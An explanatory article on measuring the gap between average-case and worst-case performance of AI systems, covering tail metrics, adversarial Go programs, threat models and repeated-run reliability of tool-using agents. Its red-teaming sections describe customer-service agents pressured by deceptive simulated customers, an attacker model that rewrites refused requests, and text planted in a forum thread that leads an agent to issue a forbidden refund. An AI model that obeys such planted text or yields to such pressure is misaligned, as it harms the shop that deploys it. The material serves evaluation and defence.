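# Average-case and worst-case performance of trained AI systems, and how to measure the gap

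## What average-case and worst-case performance mean

The average-case performance of a trained AI system is its expected score over a stated distribution of inputs or opponents. Its worst-case performance is its lowest score over a stated set of inputs, opponents or runs. The gap is average-case performance minus worst-case performance, both measured with the same metric. Leaderboards and product announcements mostly report averages, so readers can learn little about the gap from them alone.

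In the board game Go, for example, the open-source program KataGo plays far above the level of the best human professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that a second program, trained solely to beat KataGo, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Most amateurs can beat this second program, but it defeats KataGo by luring it into serious blunders. David Wu, the computer scientist who first developed KataGo, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (July 2024) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

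In Go, every opponent is trying to win, so one might have expected good average play to predict good worst-case play. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, which tends to expose the weaknesses that are easy to find. Wang and colleagues chose it as a target partly for these reasons.

### From many scores to one number

Let *x* stand for an input, which may be a question, a customer's request, a board position or an opponent. Let *s(x)* be the system's score on it, with higher scores better. In most of what follows *s(x)* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, though it could as well be a win rate or a mark out of ten. The mean over a distribution *D* is

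$$\text{mean} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[s(x)]$$

where *D* fixes how often each input turns up. A tester who changes *D* changes the mean without touching the system.

The minimum over a set *S* is

$$\min_{x\in S} s(x)$$

and no frequencies enter into it. An input that turns up once in a century counts for as much as one that turns up every hour. Everything then hangs on where the tester draws the edge of *S*, and if the edge is too generous the minimum stops being informative. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, give a small example. Suppose someone estimates the centre of a bell curve and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between the estimate and one random draw. Some possible draw makes the penalty as large as one likes, whatever the estimate, so every estimate has the same infinitely bad worst case and the criterion cannot rank them.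 In a game, *S* is a set of opponents, and exploitability (how much the best possible opponent gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play) is the corresponding measure.

The group minimum lies between the mean and the minimum. The tester sorts inputs into groups, say by language or by subject, takes the mean inside each group, and reports the lowest:

$$\min_{g} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_g}[s(x)]$$

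Here *D_g* is the distribution inside group *g*. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) uses accuracy as the score and calls this quantity worst-case group accuracy. It does not depend on how common each group is. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that it is also the lowest mean that any mixture of the groups can produce, because a weighted average never falls below its smallest term. So it remains a lower bound on the mean if the mix of users changes after release, provided that behaviour inside each group stays the same.

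A low quantile needs no groups. The α-quantile is the score that a fraction α of cases fail to exceed:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{z : P(s(x)\le z)\ge \alpha\}$$

This is the form in *Return Capping* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and a higher total is better. If the 5% quantile is 0.7, then at least one case in twenty scores 0.7 or less. Whether those cases score 0.69 or zero, the quantile does not reveal. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that finance has long used, repairs this by averaging over the whole bad tail:

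$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u\,du$$

CVaR is the mean score of the worst fraction α of cases. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from a sample by sorting the *N* results and averaging the worst α*N*, rounded up to a whole number. The paper uses losses, where the worst cases are the largest, so the sign flips. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. The paper also gives a second description, more useful for thinking about attackers, in which CVaR is the lowest mean score anyone could produce by changing how often inputs appear, if no input may become more than 1/α times as frequent as before.

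The mean, the quantile and CVaR all depend on *D*, whereas the minimum depends only on *S*. Taking α to zero does not fully remove this difference. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) note in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that the limit ignores anything to which the distribution gives probability zero, while the true minimum over a set does not. This matters in practice because an attacker can type a string of gibberish that no ordinary user would produce. The paper also describes a hybrid measure, often used for image classifiers, that takes the worst result over a set of small alterations to each ordinary image, then averages over images. This figure depends on both the distribution of images and the set of alterations, so anyone quoting it should state both.

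### One failure in 10,000

Suppose a system receives 10,000 different inputs, all equally often, and fails on exactly one of them.

| Measure | Value | What the tester must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.99% | the distribution |
| 1% quantile | 100% | the distribution and the 1% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 99% | the distribution and the 1% |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 90% | the distribution and the 0.1% |
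| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 0% | the distribution and the 0.01% |
| Group minimum, ten equal groups | 99.9% | the groups and the distribution inside each |
| Group minimum, bad input in a group of ten | 90% | the groups and the distribution inside each |
| Minimum | 0% | the set |

Under these definitions, the gap is 99.99 percentage points. For the rows in between, the worst 1% of inputs is a hundred inputs and the worst 0.1% is ten, and one input fails in each group. The 1% quantile is unaffected by the failure because the failure makes up much less than 1% of the distribution.

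If a tester who does not know about the bad input draws 1,000 test items at random, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power 1,000) of missing it and getting a perfect score. About 9% of the time the bad input comes up once, and the test shows a score of 99.9%, which implies a failure rate ten times too high. The smallest nonzero failure rate a 1,000-item test can show is 0.1%, so no result can equal the true rate of 0.01%. Tail measures do not help when the sample misses the bad input. CVaR at 1%, for example, averages the ten worst results out of the thousand, and in about 90% of tests all ten are successes. A test with no failures supports only an upper bound on the failure rate, here roughly 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is thirty times the true rate.

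After release, a million uses a day in the same proportions would produce about 100 failures daily. That may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy sentences, but not if they are wrong drug doses. A person who knows the bad input can also make the system fail every time by submitting only that input, so the mean score on that person's requests is zero. This case corresponds to the 0.01% row of the table, because an input that made up one in 10,000 uses now makes up all of that person's requests.

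### Benchmarks, sampling and agents

Most published figures for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) splits the procedure into selecting items, scoring each one and aggregating the scores. For ordinary accuracy, the tester keeps every item, marks each answer right or wrong, and takes the mean. A score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, averages over about 16,000 questions, by the count in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The distribution *D* behind such a score is therefore whatever mixture of questions the benchmark's makers put together. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write the score as a mean over subdomains, weighted by size, and imagine a biology benchmark in which one branch dominates. If 80% of the questions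 are microbiology and a model gets 95% of those right but only half of the rest, it scores 86%, which hides its weakness in the other branches. Benchmark makers also usually fix one wording per question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found that models with nearly the same average over many wordings can differ widely in how dependably they answer.

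A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, and a single pass through a benchmark does not measure this variation. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then makes a weighted random draw, called sampling. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a setting called temperature controls the draw, and at temperature zero the software should always choose the most likely token and so produce the same output every time. In practice, outputs can vary even at this setting. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens; then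 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many requests other users are sending. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and since computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When the developers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical.

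For a language model, *s(x)* is random, so a tester has to decide whether to report its average over runs or its lowest value. The choice matters a good deal in the one-in-10,000 example. If the failure happens by chance on each run, at the same rate for every input, then no input is more likely than another to trigger it, and a person who wants the failure has to keep trying. Ten thousand attempts would produce at least one failure about 63% of the time.

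In work on language models, an agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, whereas in the Go literature the word just means a player. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an e-mail account. The model writes a call to one of them, the software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit. The score usually covers the whole run, so small error rates add up over the steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error that ruins the run, and the steps are independent, a 200-step run fails about 2% of the time. Real agents can fail less often than this because a model may notice and fix an error, or more often because it may base many later steps on one. Agents also have a larger set *S*, because anything a stranger can write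 on a web page that the agent opens becomes part of its input.

### Why training on an average leaves rare inputs poorly learned

Training usually minimises a mean as well, because the standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model to make its average loss over the training examples as small as possible. If the examples are divided into groups, this average is the sum of each group's average loss weighted by its share of the data, so a group making up 1% of the data has a weight of 0.01. Lowering that group's loss by one point reduces the overall average about as much as lowering the loss on all other examples by 0.01 points. If the model lacks the capacity for both, training will favour whichever reduces the average more, often the improvement on common cases.

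Sagawa and colleagues tested what this does to real networks. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so the background nearly always indicates the type of bird. A network trained normally reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images and 60.0% on its worst group. The same procedure, used to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, gave 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% on the worst group.

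Low weight in the average cannot be the whole explanation. Those networks had fitted practically every training image, including the rare ones, and a model with zero training loss minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Training the face network directly on its worst group's loss, with other settings at their defaults, left the worst-group figure at 41.1%. A likelier explanation is that a large network can memorise 56 unusual pictures while relying on the background for everything else, and memorising pictures does not help it classify new ones.

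The trade-off between groups appeared when the experimenters added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting all the training images. With this penalty, a network trained on average loss classified only 35.7% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly on the training images and 21.3% on new images, while its average accuracy on new images was still 95.7%. Training on the worst group's loss with the same penalty raised accuracy on new images to 84.6% for the worst group and 96.6% on average. In this case at least, the poor worst-group accuracy came mostly from the choice of objective. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a more severe version of the same pattern, in which training on average loss gave moderate average accuracy and close to zero accuracy on the worst groups.

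These classifiers have a handful of groups that somebody labelled in advance, and the fix depends on those labels. Language models also learn most of what they know by minimising an average loss over text, so rare kinds of text have little weight in their training too. It is harder to say how much of the Waterbirds result carries over to them, because nobody has a list of the groups. KataGo similarly trained on games it played against itself, so a kind of position that self-play seldom produces has little weight in what it learns, and no one had thought to label that kind of position before an adversary started winning with it.

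## Choosing which worst case to measure

Two careful testers who choose the set *S* differently can report very different worst cases for the same system. For example, a shop's refund agent may follow its rules however an honest request is worded, but break them when a customer lies persistently. Before running a test, testers must decide which inputs to allow, what counts as a failure and who judges it, what the attacker can see, what resources the attacker may use, and what to compare the result with.

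If someone is trying to cause the failure, all of these decisions except the comparison make up the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that a claim of robustness can't be tested without one. Without those assumptions, the claim is either impossible to refute, because its maker can always object that a successful attack did not count, or too easy to refute, because almost anything could count as a successful attack.

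### Inputs, failures and access

In Go, the rules determine most of what a test should allow an adversary to do. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained could only place stones or pass, like any other player. An attack that Lan and colleagues published in 2022 instead made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker with that power could more easily make KataGo resign.

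The definition of failure matters as much. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents against simulated customers who want something the rules forbid, such as cancelling a ticket that does not qualify. It counts only the forbidden action as a failure. An agent that tries to cancel the ticket but calls the wrong tool does its job badly but passes, because the customer gains nothing. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has six models serve as a retailer's agent. It records a failure if the agent uses a forbidden tool or leaves the shop's database in any state but the correct one. An agent that resists a fraud and then refuses a legitimate return fails under this rule but passes under the first. Both rules rely mainly on recorded actions, so errors by automated judges affect the results less.

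Researchers sort attackers by access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can calculate how each change to an input would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Wang and colleagues used gray-box access, which falls between the two. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests are the most common because they permit the strongest attacks. A system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

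Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, whatever access the attacker has. Security engineers call this rule Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a key secret if it is easy to replace and if no amount of querying reveals it. A shop's refund rules do not qualify, because customers learn them from refused requests.

### How hard to press

The mildest worst case is the lowest score over several runs on one unchanged input. It suits a job that nobody wants to sabotage but that has to come out right every time, such as an overnight program that reconciles invoices. Harmless variation presses a little harder. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reword the instructions, reorder the fields in a database's replies and make tools time out, and they leave deliberate attacks out of scope. *AI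 Agent Systems* (2026) gives a formula for the worst result under such changes:

$$\text{WorstSucc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{m} s_{i,m}$$

Here $s_{i,m}$ is the outcome on version *m* of task *i*. The formula takes the worst outcome for each task and averages these over the *N* tasks. The number of versions should be reported, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each version scores about 77% with five versions and 36% with twenty.

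For a public service that owes everyone the same quality, the weakest group of inputs is the better choice, but it can be measured only where someone has labelled the groups. Rare natural inputs matter most for systems that run millions of times or can kill with a single failure. A random sample will usually miss these inputs, as in the one-in-10,000 example. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the point that the tester should also state the operating conditions, such as the weather a delivery robot will meet, without assuming an attacker.

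An attacker who designs the attack for this particular system and revises it when it fails is the hardest case, and the right one to measure wherever somebody gains from the system's failure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why a fixed attack is much weaker. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a distribution over inputs, so the defender can sample from it and train on the samples. A test against a fixed attack is therefore closer to an average-case measurement on unusual data.

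A test that is too weak underestimates how often a model fails in the worst case. In TACT-Bench, the six models failed in about 20% of episodes on average when the simulated customer had a goal and some facts but no prescribed tactics. They failed in 39% when the customer had a cover story and a series of escalating tactics to use after each refusal. Even 39% is probably too low, because the customer adapted to each reply but nobody redesigned the tactics for each model.

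A test can also be too strong. A tool that only three employees can access does not need to withstand attacks from outsiders, and requiring it to may mean rejecting a useful system or adding defences that block honest requests. A successful attack also gives no estimate of how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Even the strongest test misses some failures. For example, a customer cannot make a tool time out, so an agent that resists every lying customer may still fail during an outage.

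### The small-perturbation set

Image classifiers supplied the most heavily studied worst case. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. Most later work on defences took *S* to be the images within a small distance ε of an ordinary one, often meaning that no pixel changes by more than ε. In symbols, the hybrid measure from the previous section is

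$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\min_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon} s(x')\right]$$

where *d* is the distance. The set has a precise edge, and because a tiny change should not turn a cat into a dog, the correct label stays the same and nobody has to judge each case.

Gilmer and colleagues object that the small-perturbation set matches few real attackers. They distinguish five types of attacker, who can use only changes that no human would notice, any change that preserves the content, any input that looks genuine, any input that carries a payload (such as a working virus), or any input at all. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match needs viewers to be able to follow the fight but has no reason to hide changes to the video, and real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. Carlini and colleagues accept that the set is highly limited but defend it as an exercise, arguing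 that a system that fails even there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. According to *SoK* (2024), research has since extended to inputs that merely look genuine or carry a payload.

Language models have no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker can change an input. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) gives two reasons: inputs are made of discrete tokens, and attackers can usually write almost whatever they like. Evaluations now largely limit the attacker's effort instead.

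### Stating the attack budget

If the attacker has no limits, worst-case performance cannot rank systems, because they would all score zero. As Carlini and colleagues note, such an attacker could alter the network's weights directly. No Go program plays perfectly, so an opponent with unlimited computation would beat them all without breaking the rules. With unlimited samples, an attacker would eventually get a forbidden answer from a language model that produces one only once in a billion samples.

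Wang and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, because someone could beat KataGo simply by training a Go player for long enough to surpass it. They therefore tracked how much computation their adversary used in training and in play. Amateurs can beat the adversary, which also showed that it was not winning through general strength.

A success rate can also mislead if it leaves out how much effort the attack took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that writes a defamatory article at the first request and another that does so at the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten queries, the attack success rate is 100% for both. The paper borrows the idea of a work factor from computer security, meaning the computation needed to break a system, and counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses. In one experiment, a second language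 model rewrote the request after each refusal. Within ten queries it succeeded on 99% of harmful requests against a small model and 97% against a larger model of the same family. Reaching a 50% success rate took 15.5 trillion operations for the small model and 38.9 trillion for the larger. Part of that difference is the extra computation needed to run a larger target, which the count includes but which a company's customers may not pay for themselves. For a single model, the computation needed varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so an overall figure can hide categories in which attacks take much less computation.

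*AdversariaLLM* tracks queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and counts the resources used to find an attack separately from those used to sample answers with it. Some attacks barely search and rely on asking many times. Testers may also deliberately allow a very large budget, as in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), whose tests are meant to establish whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. This is reasonable when the report says so, but it is not reasonable to compare the resulting success rates with figures from a different threat model. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about attacks on robots, where making a machine follow a path the attacker picked is a different achievement from making it drop something.

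### Three definitions of robustness from Go

It is not obvious what counts as a small change to a Go position, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose three definitions of robustness that place no limit on how an attack looks. They intend the ideas to apply to other agents too.

Human robustness compares the system with a person of ordinary skill, a standard that comes from patent law. Suppose an all-knowing observer may hand some of the system's decisions to that person. The system is human-robust in a given environment if the observer can find no moment at which the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer picks the moments because a person who had to choose them would need to foresee the system's failures. The environment must be specified because a contrived opponent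 could always put a machine at a disadvantage and resign on detecting a human. In Go, the environment is the set of opponents that someone could train with reasonable computation and gray-box access. KataGo is not human-robust there, because an amateur can find the moves that would have saved its lost games. For other agents, the test would be whether a competent employee would have avoided the error. This test is easy to understand, but it is expensive to run and does not count failures that people share.

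Training-compute robustness turns the attacker's budget into the score. For a policy π (a program's way of choosing moves) and a level *p*, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\text{compute to train an opponent that beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\}$$

where the opponent may use no more computation per move than π does. The minimum runs over all methods of training, which nobody can try, so experiments only ever give an upper bound. Wang and colleagues' adversary, with its win rate above 97%, used under 14% of KataGo's training computation, so KataGo's robustness at the 3% level is at most 14% of what it cost to train. Access matters here as well. A copy of π wins half its games against π, so an attacker who can copy the weights needs no training at all, and the white-box figure at the 50% level is zero for every program. For agents outside games, the equivalent is the computation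 needed to train an attacker that makes them fail badly.

Inference-compute robustness, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, concerns whether a system can correct its own mistakes when it has longer to think. They measure how fast a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more, and take the slowest rise over all the adversaries in the threat model. For comparison, they let the program search more against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. If its win rate rises much more slowly against the adversary than against the copy, extra search is not repairing the weakness. A system can do better by this definition than by others. One retrained KataGo network largely overcame a certain attack by searching more, even though the attack had taken little compute to find and relied on a blunder that amateurs avoid.

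### Specifications for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent read orders and issue refunds. Its policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, to the original card or to a gift card already on the account. The tester might write:

| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | Any messages, true or false, from a customer logged in to one account, including earlier honest business in the same conversation. Any text outsiders can put where the agent reads it, such as reviews. No access to staff accounts, the database or the weights. |
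| Failure and judge | The final database contains a refund that the policy forbids. A program checks this, and a person decides cases the policy leaves open. The program counts wrongly refused refunds separately. |
| What the attacker sees | The agent's replies and the public returns policy. In a second test, the agent's full instructions as well. |
| What the attacker may spend | Two weeks of work and $500 of computing to adapt the attack to this agent, then 20 conversations per scenario of up to 50 customer messages each. |
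| Comparison | The same score on a random sample of last month's refund conversations, on the same scenarios with a customer who simply asks, and for trained clerks facing the same attacker. |

If the attacker gets a forbidden refund in 12 of the 20 conversations in the worst scenario, the agent scores 40% there. If the agent avoids forbidden refunds in 99% of last month's conversations, the gap is 59 percentage points.

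The input set includes legitimate requests made before an attack because, in TACT-Bench, the average failure rate rose from 39% to 56% when the simulated customer first completed an unrelated legitimate request. It also includes reviews and other outside text. In a case from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an agent asked only to summarise a forum thread refunded a non-refundable gift-card order because of text planted in the thread.

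Counting wrongful refusals separately keeps an agent from looking safe just because it refuses everything. In one TACT-Bench case, a customer returns a speaker and asks for the refund as a new gift card sent to an unapproved e-mail address. The agent should refuse the gift card but still complete the return, with the refund going to the card on file. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that the average does not hide rare catastrophes.

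The second test shows the attacker the agent's instructions, in case they leak. Hashemi Rad and colleagues hide the policy from their attacker, whereas Nakash and colleagues supply it. With GPT-4o as an airline's agent, Nakash and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who pressed the same requests without a strategy. The stronger attacker also planned its approach, so the difference isn't due only to seeing the policy. Running the same attack method with and without the instructions would isolate that effect.

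The attacker's budget is the hardest part to justify, and it should be based on what the attacker could gain. A thief would have little reason to spend $500 to steal a $30 refund unless the same trick also worked on a thousand other orders.

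## Measuring variation across runs, wordings and groups

The specification for the refund agent assumes that somebody wants the agent to fail, but the agent can also treat honest customers unevenly. It may grant a refund on one run and refuse the same refund on the next, or understand one customer's wording and misread another's. Testers can measure this variation with ordinary test items by running each item several times, trying it in several wordings, and comparing the results across groups.

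### Repeated runs of one task

The tester runs the agent *K* times on each of *T* tasks. Before every run, the tester restores the database, files and accounts to their starting state so that one run can't affect the next. Each run counts as a success or a failure. The success rate on task *t*, written $\hat p_t$, is the share of its runs that succeed, and the mean of these rates over all tasks is the agent's average score.

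The same runs yield two more figures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a task with a true success rate *p* and independent runs, they are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

and the figure for a whole test is the mean over its tasks. pass@k suits a programmer who asks a coding agent for a fix, runs the tests, and asks again if they fail, because one good answer is enough and the programmer can recognise it. pass^k suits a job that nobody checks. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same line between tools whose output a person reviews and agents whose output is the final action. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unfit to work alone.

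Suppose two agents take a ten-task test. Agent A always solves the same eight tasks and never the other two. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A single pass through the test cannot separate these agents, since B will often score eight out of ten too. But they need different treatment. The owner of agent A can find the two tasks it fails and send them to a person. Agent B has no fixed set of tasks that it fails, and it is very unlikely to do all ten correctly five times in a row.

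The tester has to compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall mean to the fifth power instead gives 33% for both agents, which is right for B but far too low for A. This shortcut does give a lower bound, because the mean of the powers can never fall below the power of the mean. An agent with an 80% average therefore has a pass^5 somewhere between 33% and 80%, and a published average alone cannot narrow that range.

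Outcome consistency, the last row of the table, is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. It is the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$.

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Consistency is also twice the probability that two runs of the same task agree, minus one, so Agent B's 0.36 means that two of its runs on a task agree 68% of the time. An earlier preprint of the paper misstated the calculation. The formula above is from the final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

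An agent that fails every task on every run also gets a perfect consistency score of 1, so the score means little without the average success rate beside it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a customer's refund on three of five identical attempts. Its success rate on that task is 60%, and its consistency is 0.04, close to the lowest possible score.

With few runs per task, the formula overstates consistency. If agent B solves a task 80% of the time, it will succeed in all five of five runs about a third of the time, and the formula then gives that task a consistency of 1. Averaged over many such tasks, five runs would give B a consistency of about 0.49, when the true value is 0.36. A tester can remove this bias by replacing the measured value *C* with (*KC* − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of runs per task, which turns 0.49 back into 0.36. Raising an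 observed success rate to the power *k* also tends to overstate pass^k. A safer estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs, chosen from the *K* runs, that contain only successes. For a task with four successes in five runs, this gives a pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%, while squaring the observed rate gives 64%.

Five runs will usually miss rare failures. An agent that fails on 2% of its runs gets through five without a failure 90% of the time. If the tester launches all five within a minute, they also share the same server load and the same state of any live website, so the results will vary less than those a customer sees over a month. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the same tests at regular intervals because databases, interfaces and web pages change after the first test.

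### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Evaluators can also fix a success rate and estimate the length of task an agent can complete at that rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calls this length a time horizon. It measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. METR uses the curve to find the lengths at which the model's chance of success is 50% and 80%. The 80% length is always shorter for the same model.

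How much shorter depends on the steepness of the curve. If *t* is the length of the task, $h_{50}$ the 50% horizon and β the steepness, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,\ln\frac{h_{50}}{t}$$

and the length at which a model succeeds with probability *p* is therefore

$$h_p = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes and its 99% horizon is a little over a minute. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only seven and a half minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can thus differ fourfold at 80%, so the 80% horizon is more useful for deciding what to delegate. The 99% horizon is less trustworthy, because it assumes the curve keeps its shape far from most of the data.

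A time horizon reflects average success across tasks of similar length. A model with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes may solve 80% of half-hour tasks every time and always fail the rest, or it may solve each task on 80% of attempts. Distinguishing these cases requires running each task repeatedly and measuring its success rate.

### Fifteen models under repetition and disturbance

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the largest test of this kind among this section's studies of models that act through tools. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and the study used the 165 questions in the benchmark's validation set. τ-bench simulates airline customers, and an agent passes a task only if it leaves the airline's database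 in the correct final state. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Every model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that random sampling would not cause the differences between runs. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. In other runs they injected faults such as time-outs and server errors into 20% of the agents' tool calls, or changed the data format by renaming fields and writing "14:00:00" as "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100.

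They scored robustness as accuracy under a disturbance divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight. Outcome consistency is only a third of the consistency score, and the rest measures how similar the agent's actions were across runs and how much its costs varied. The overall score excludes safety, as described in the previous section.

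Overall reliability rose only slightly across the two years of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all 15 models, with a visible gap between pass@k and pass^k, so an agent that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that a more capable model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs.

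Other measures did improve. Newer models broke the airline's rules less often, and each company's most capable model had the best record, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration (whether a model that claims 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time) also improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination (whether a model is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong) improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures. Discrimination is more useful than calibration for limiting the damage from bad runs, because it would let an agent hand over the tasks it is about to get wrong.

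Nearly all the models coped well with the injected faults and the changed data formats, but the fault test was milder than the 20% rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten persists through all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so if the experiments followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. The researchers say that their disturbances cover only part of what agents encounter in use.

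Rewording separated the models much more clearly. On τ-bench most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several dropped sharply. The researchers attribute this to the airline agent having only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading tends to lead to the same action. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search, and every later step builds on it.

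The trend over time is less certain than the comparison between measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at the provider's default. Many of the newer models are of this kind, so some of the inconsistency in recent releases may come from random sampling that the older models did not have. Each benchmark also used only one agent program, and a single τ-bench task is worth nearly four percentage points. These limitations seem unlikely to cause the low consistency itself, which appears for every model on both benchmarks.

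Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability of current models should be measured separately from their accuracy. They accept that this would be redundant for a perfect model, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence, but they deny that this applies to any current model. Of two models with equal accuracy, one can fail on the same identifiable tasks each time while the other's failures vary between runs, and only the fixed failures are easy to debug or guard against. They expect reliability to remain worth measuring separately because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

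The objection holds only when a model is close to perfect, and how close depends on how many times the job has to succeed. The possible range for pass^5 is 47 points wide at an 80% average, 18 points at 95% and 4 points at 99%. But for a job that runs on 100 nights, an agent with a 99% average could have a pass^100 anywhere from 37% to 99%. A shop that runs its invoicing agent every night therefore still needs the repeated-run figures, even if the agent's accuracy looks nearly perfect on a leaderboard.

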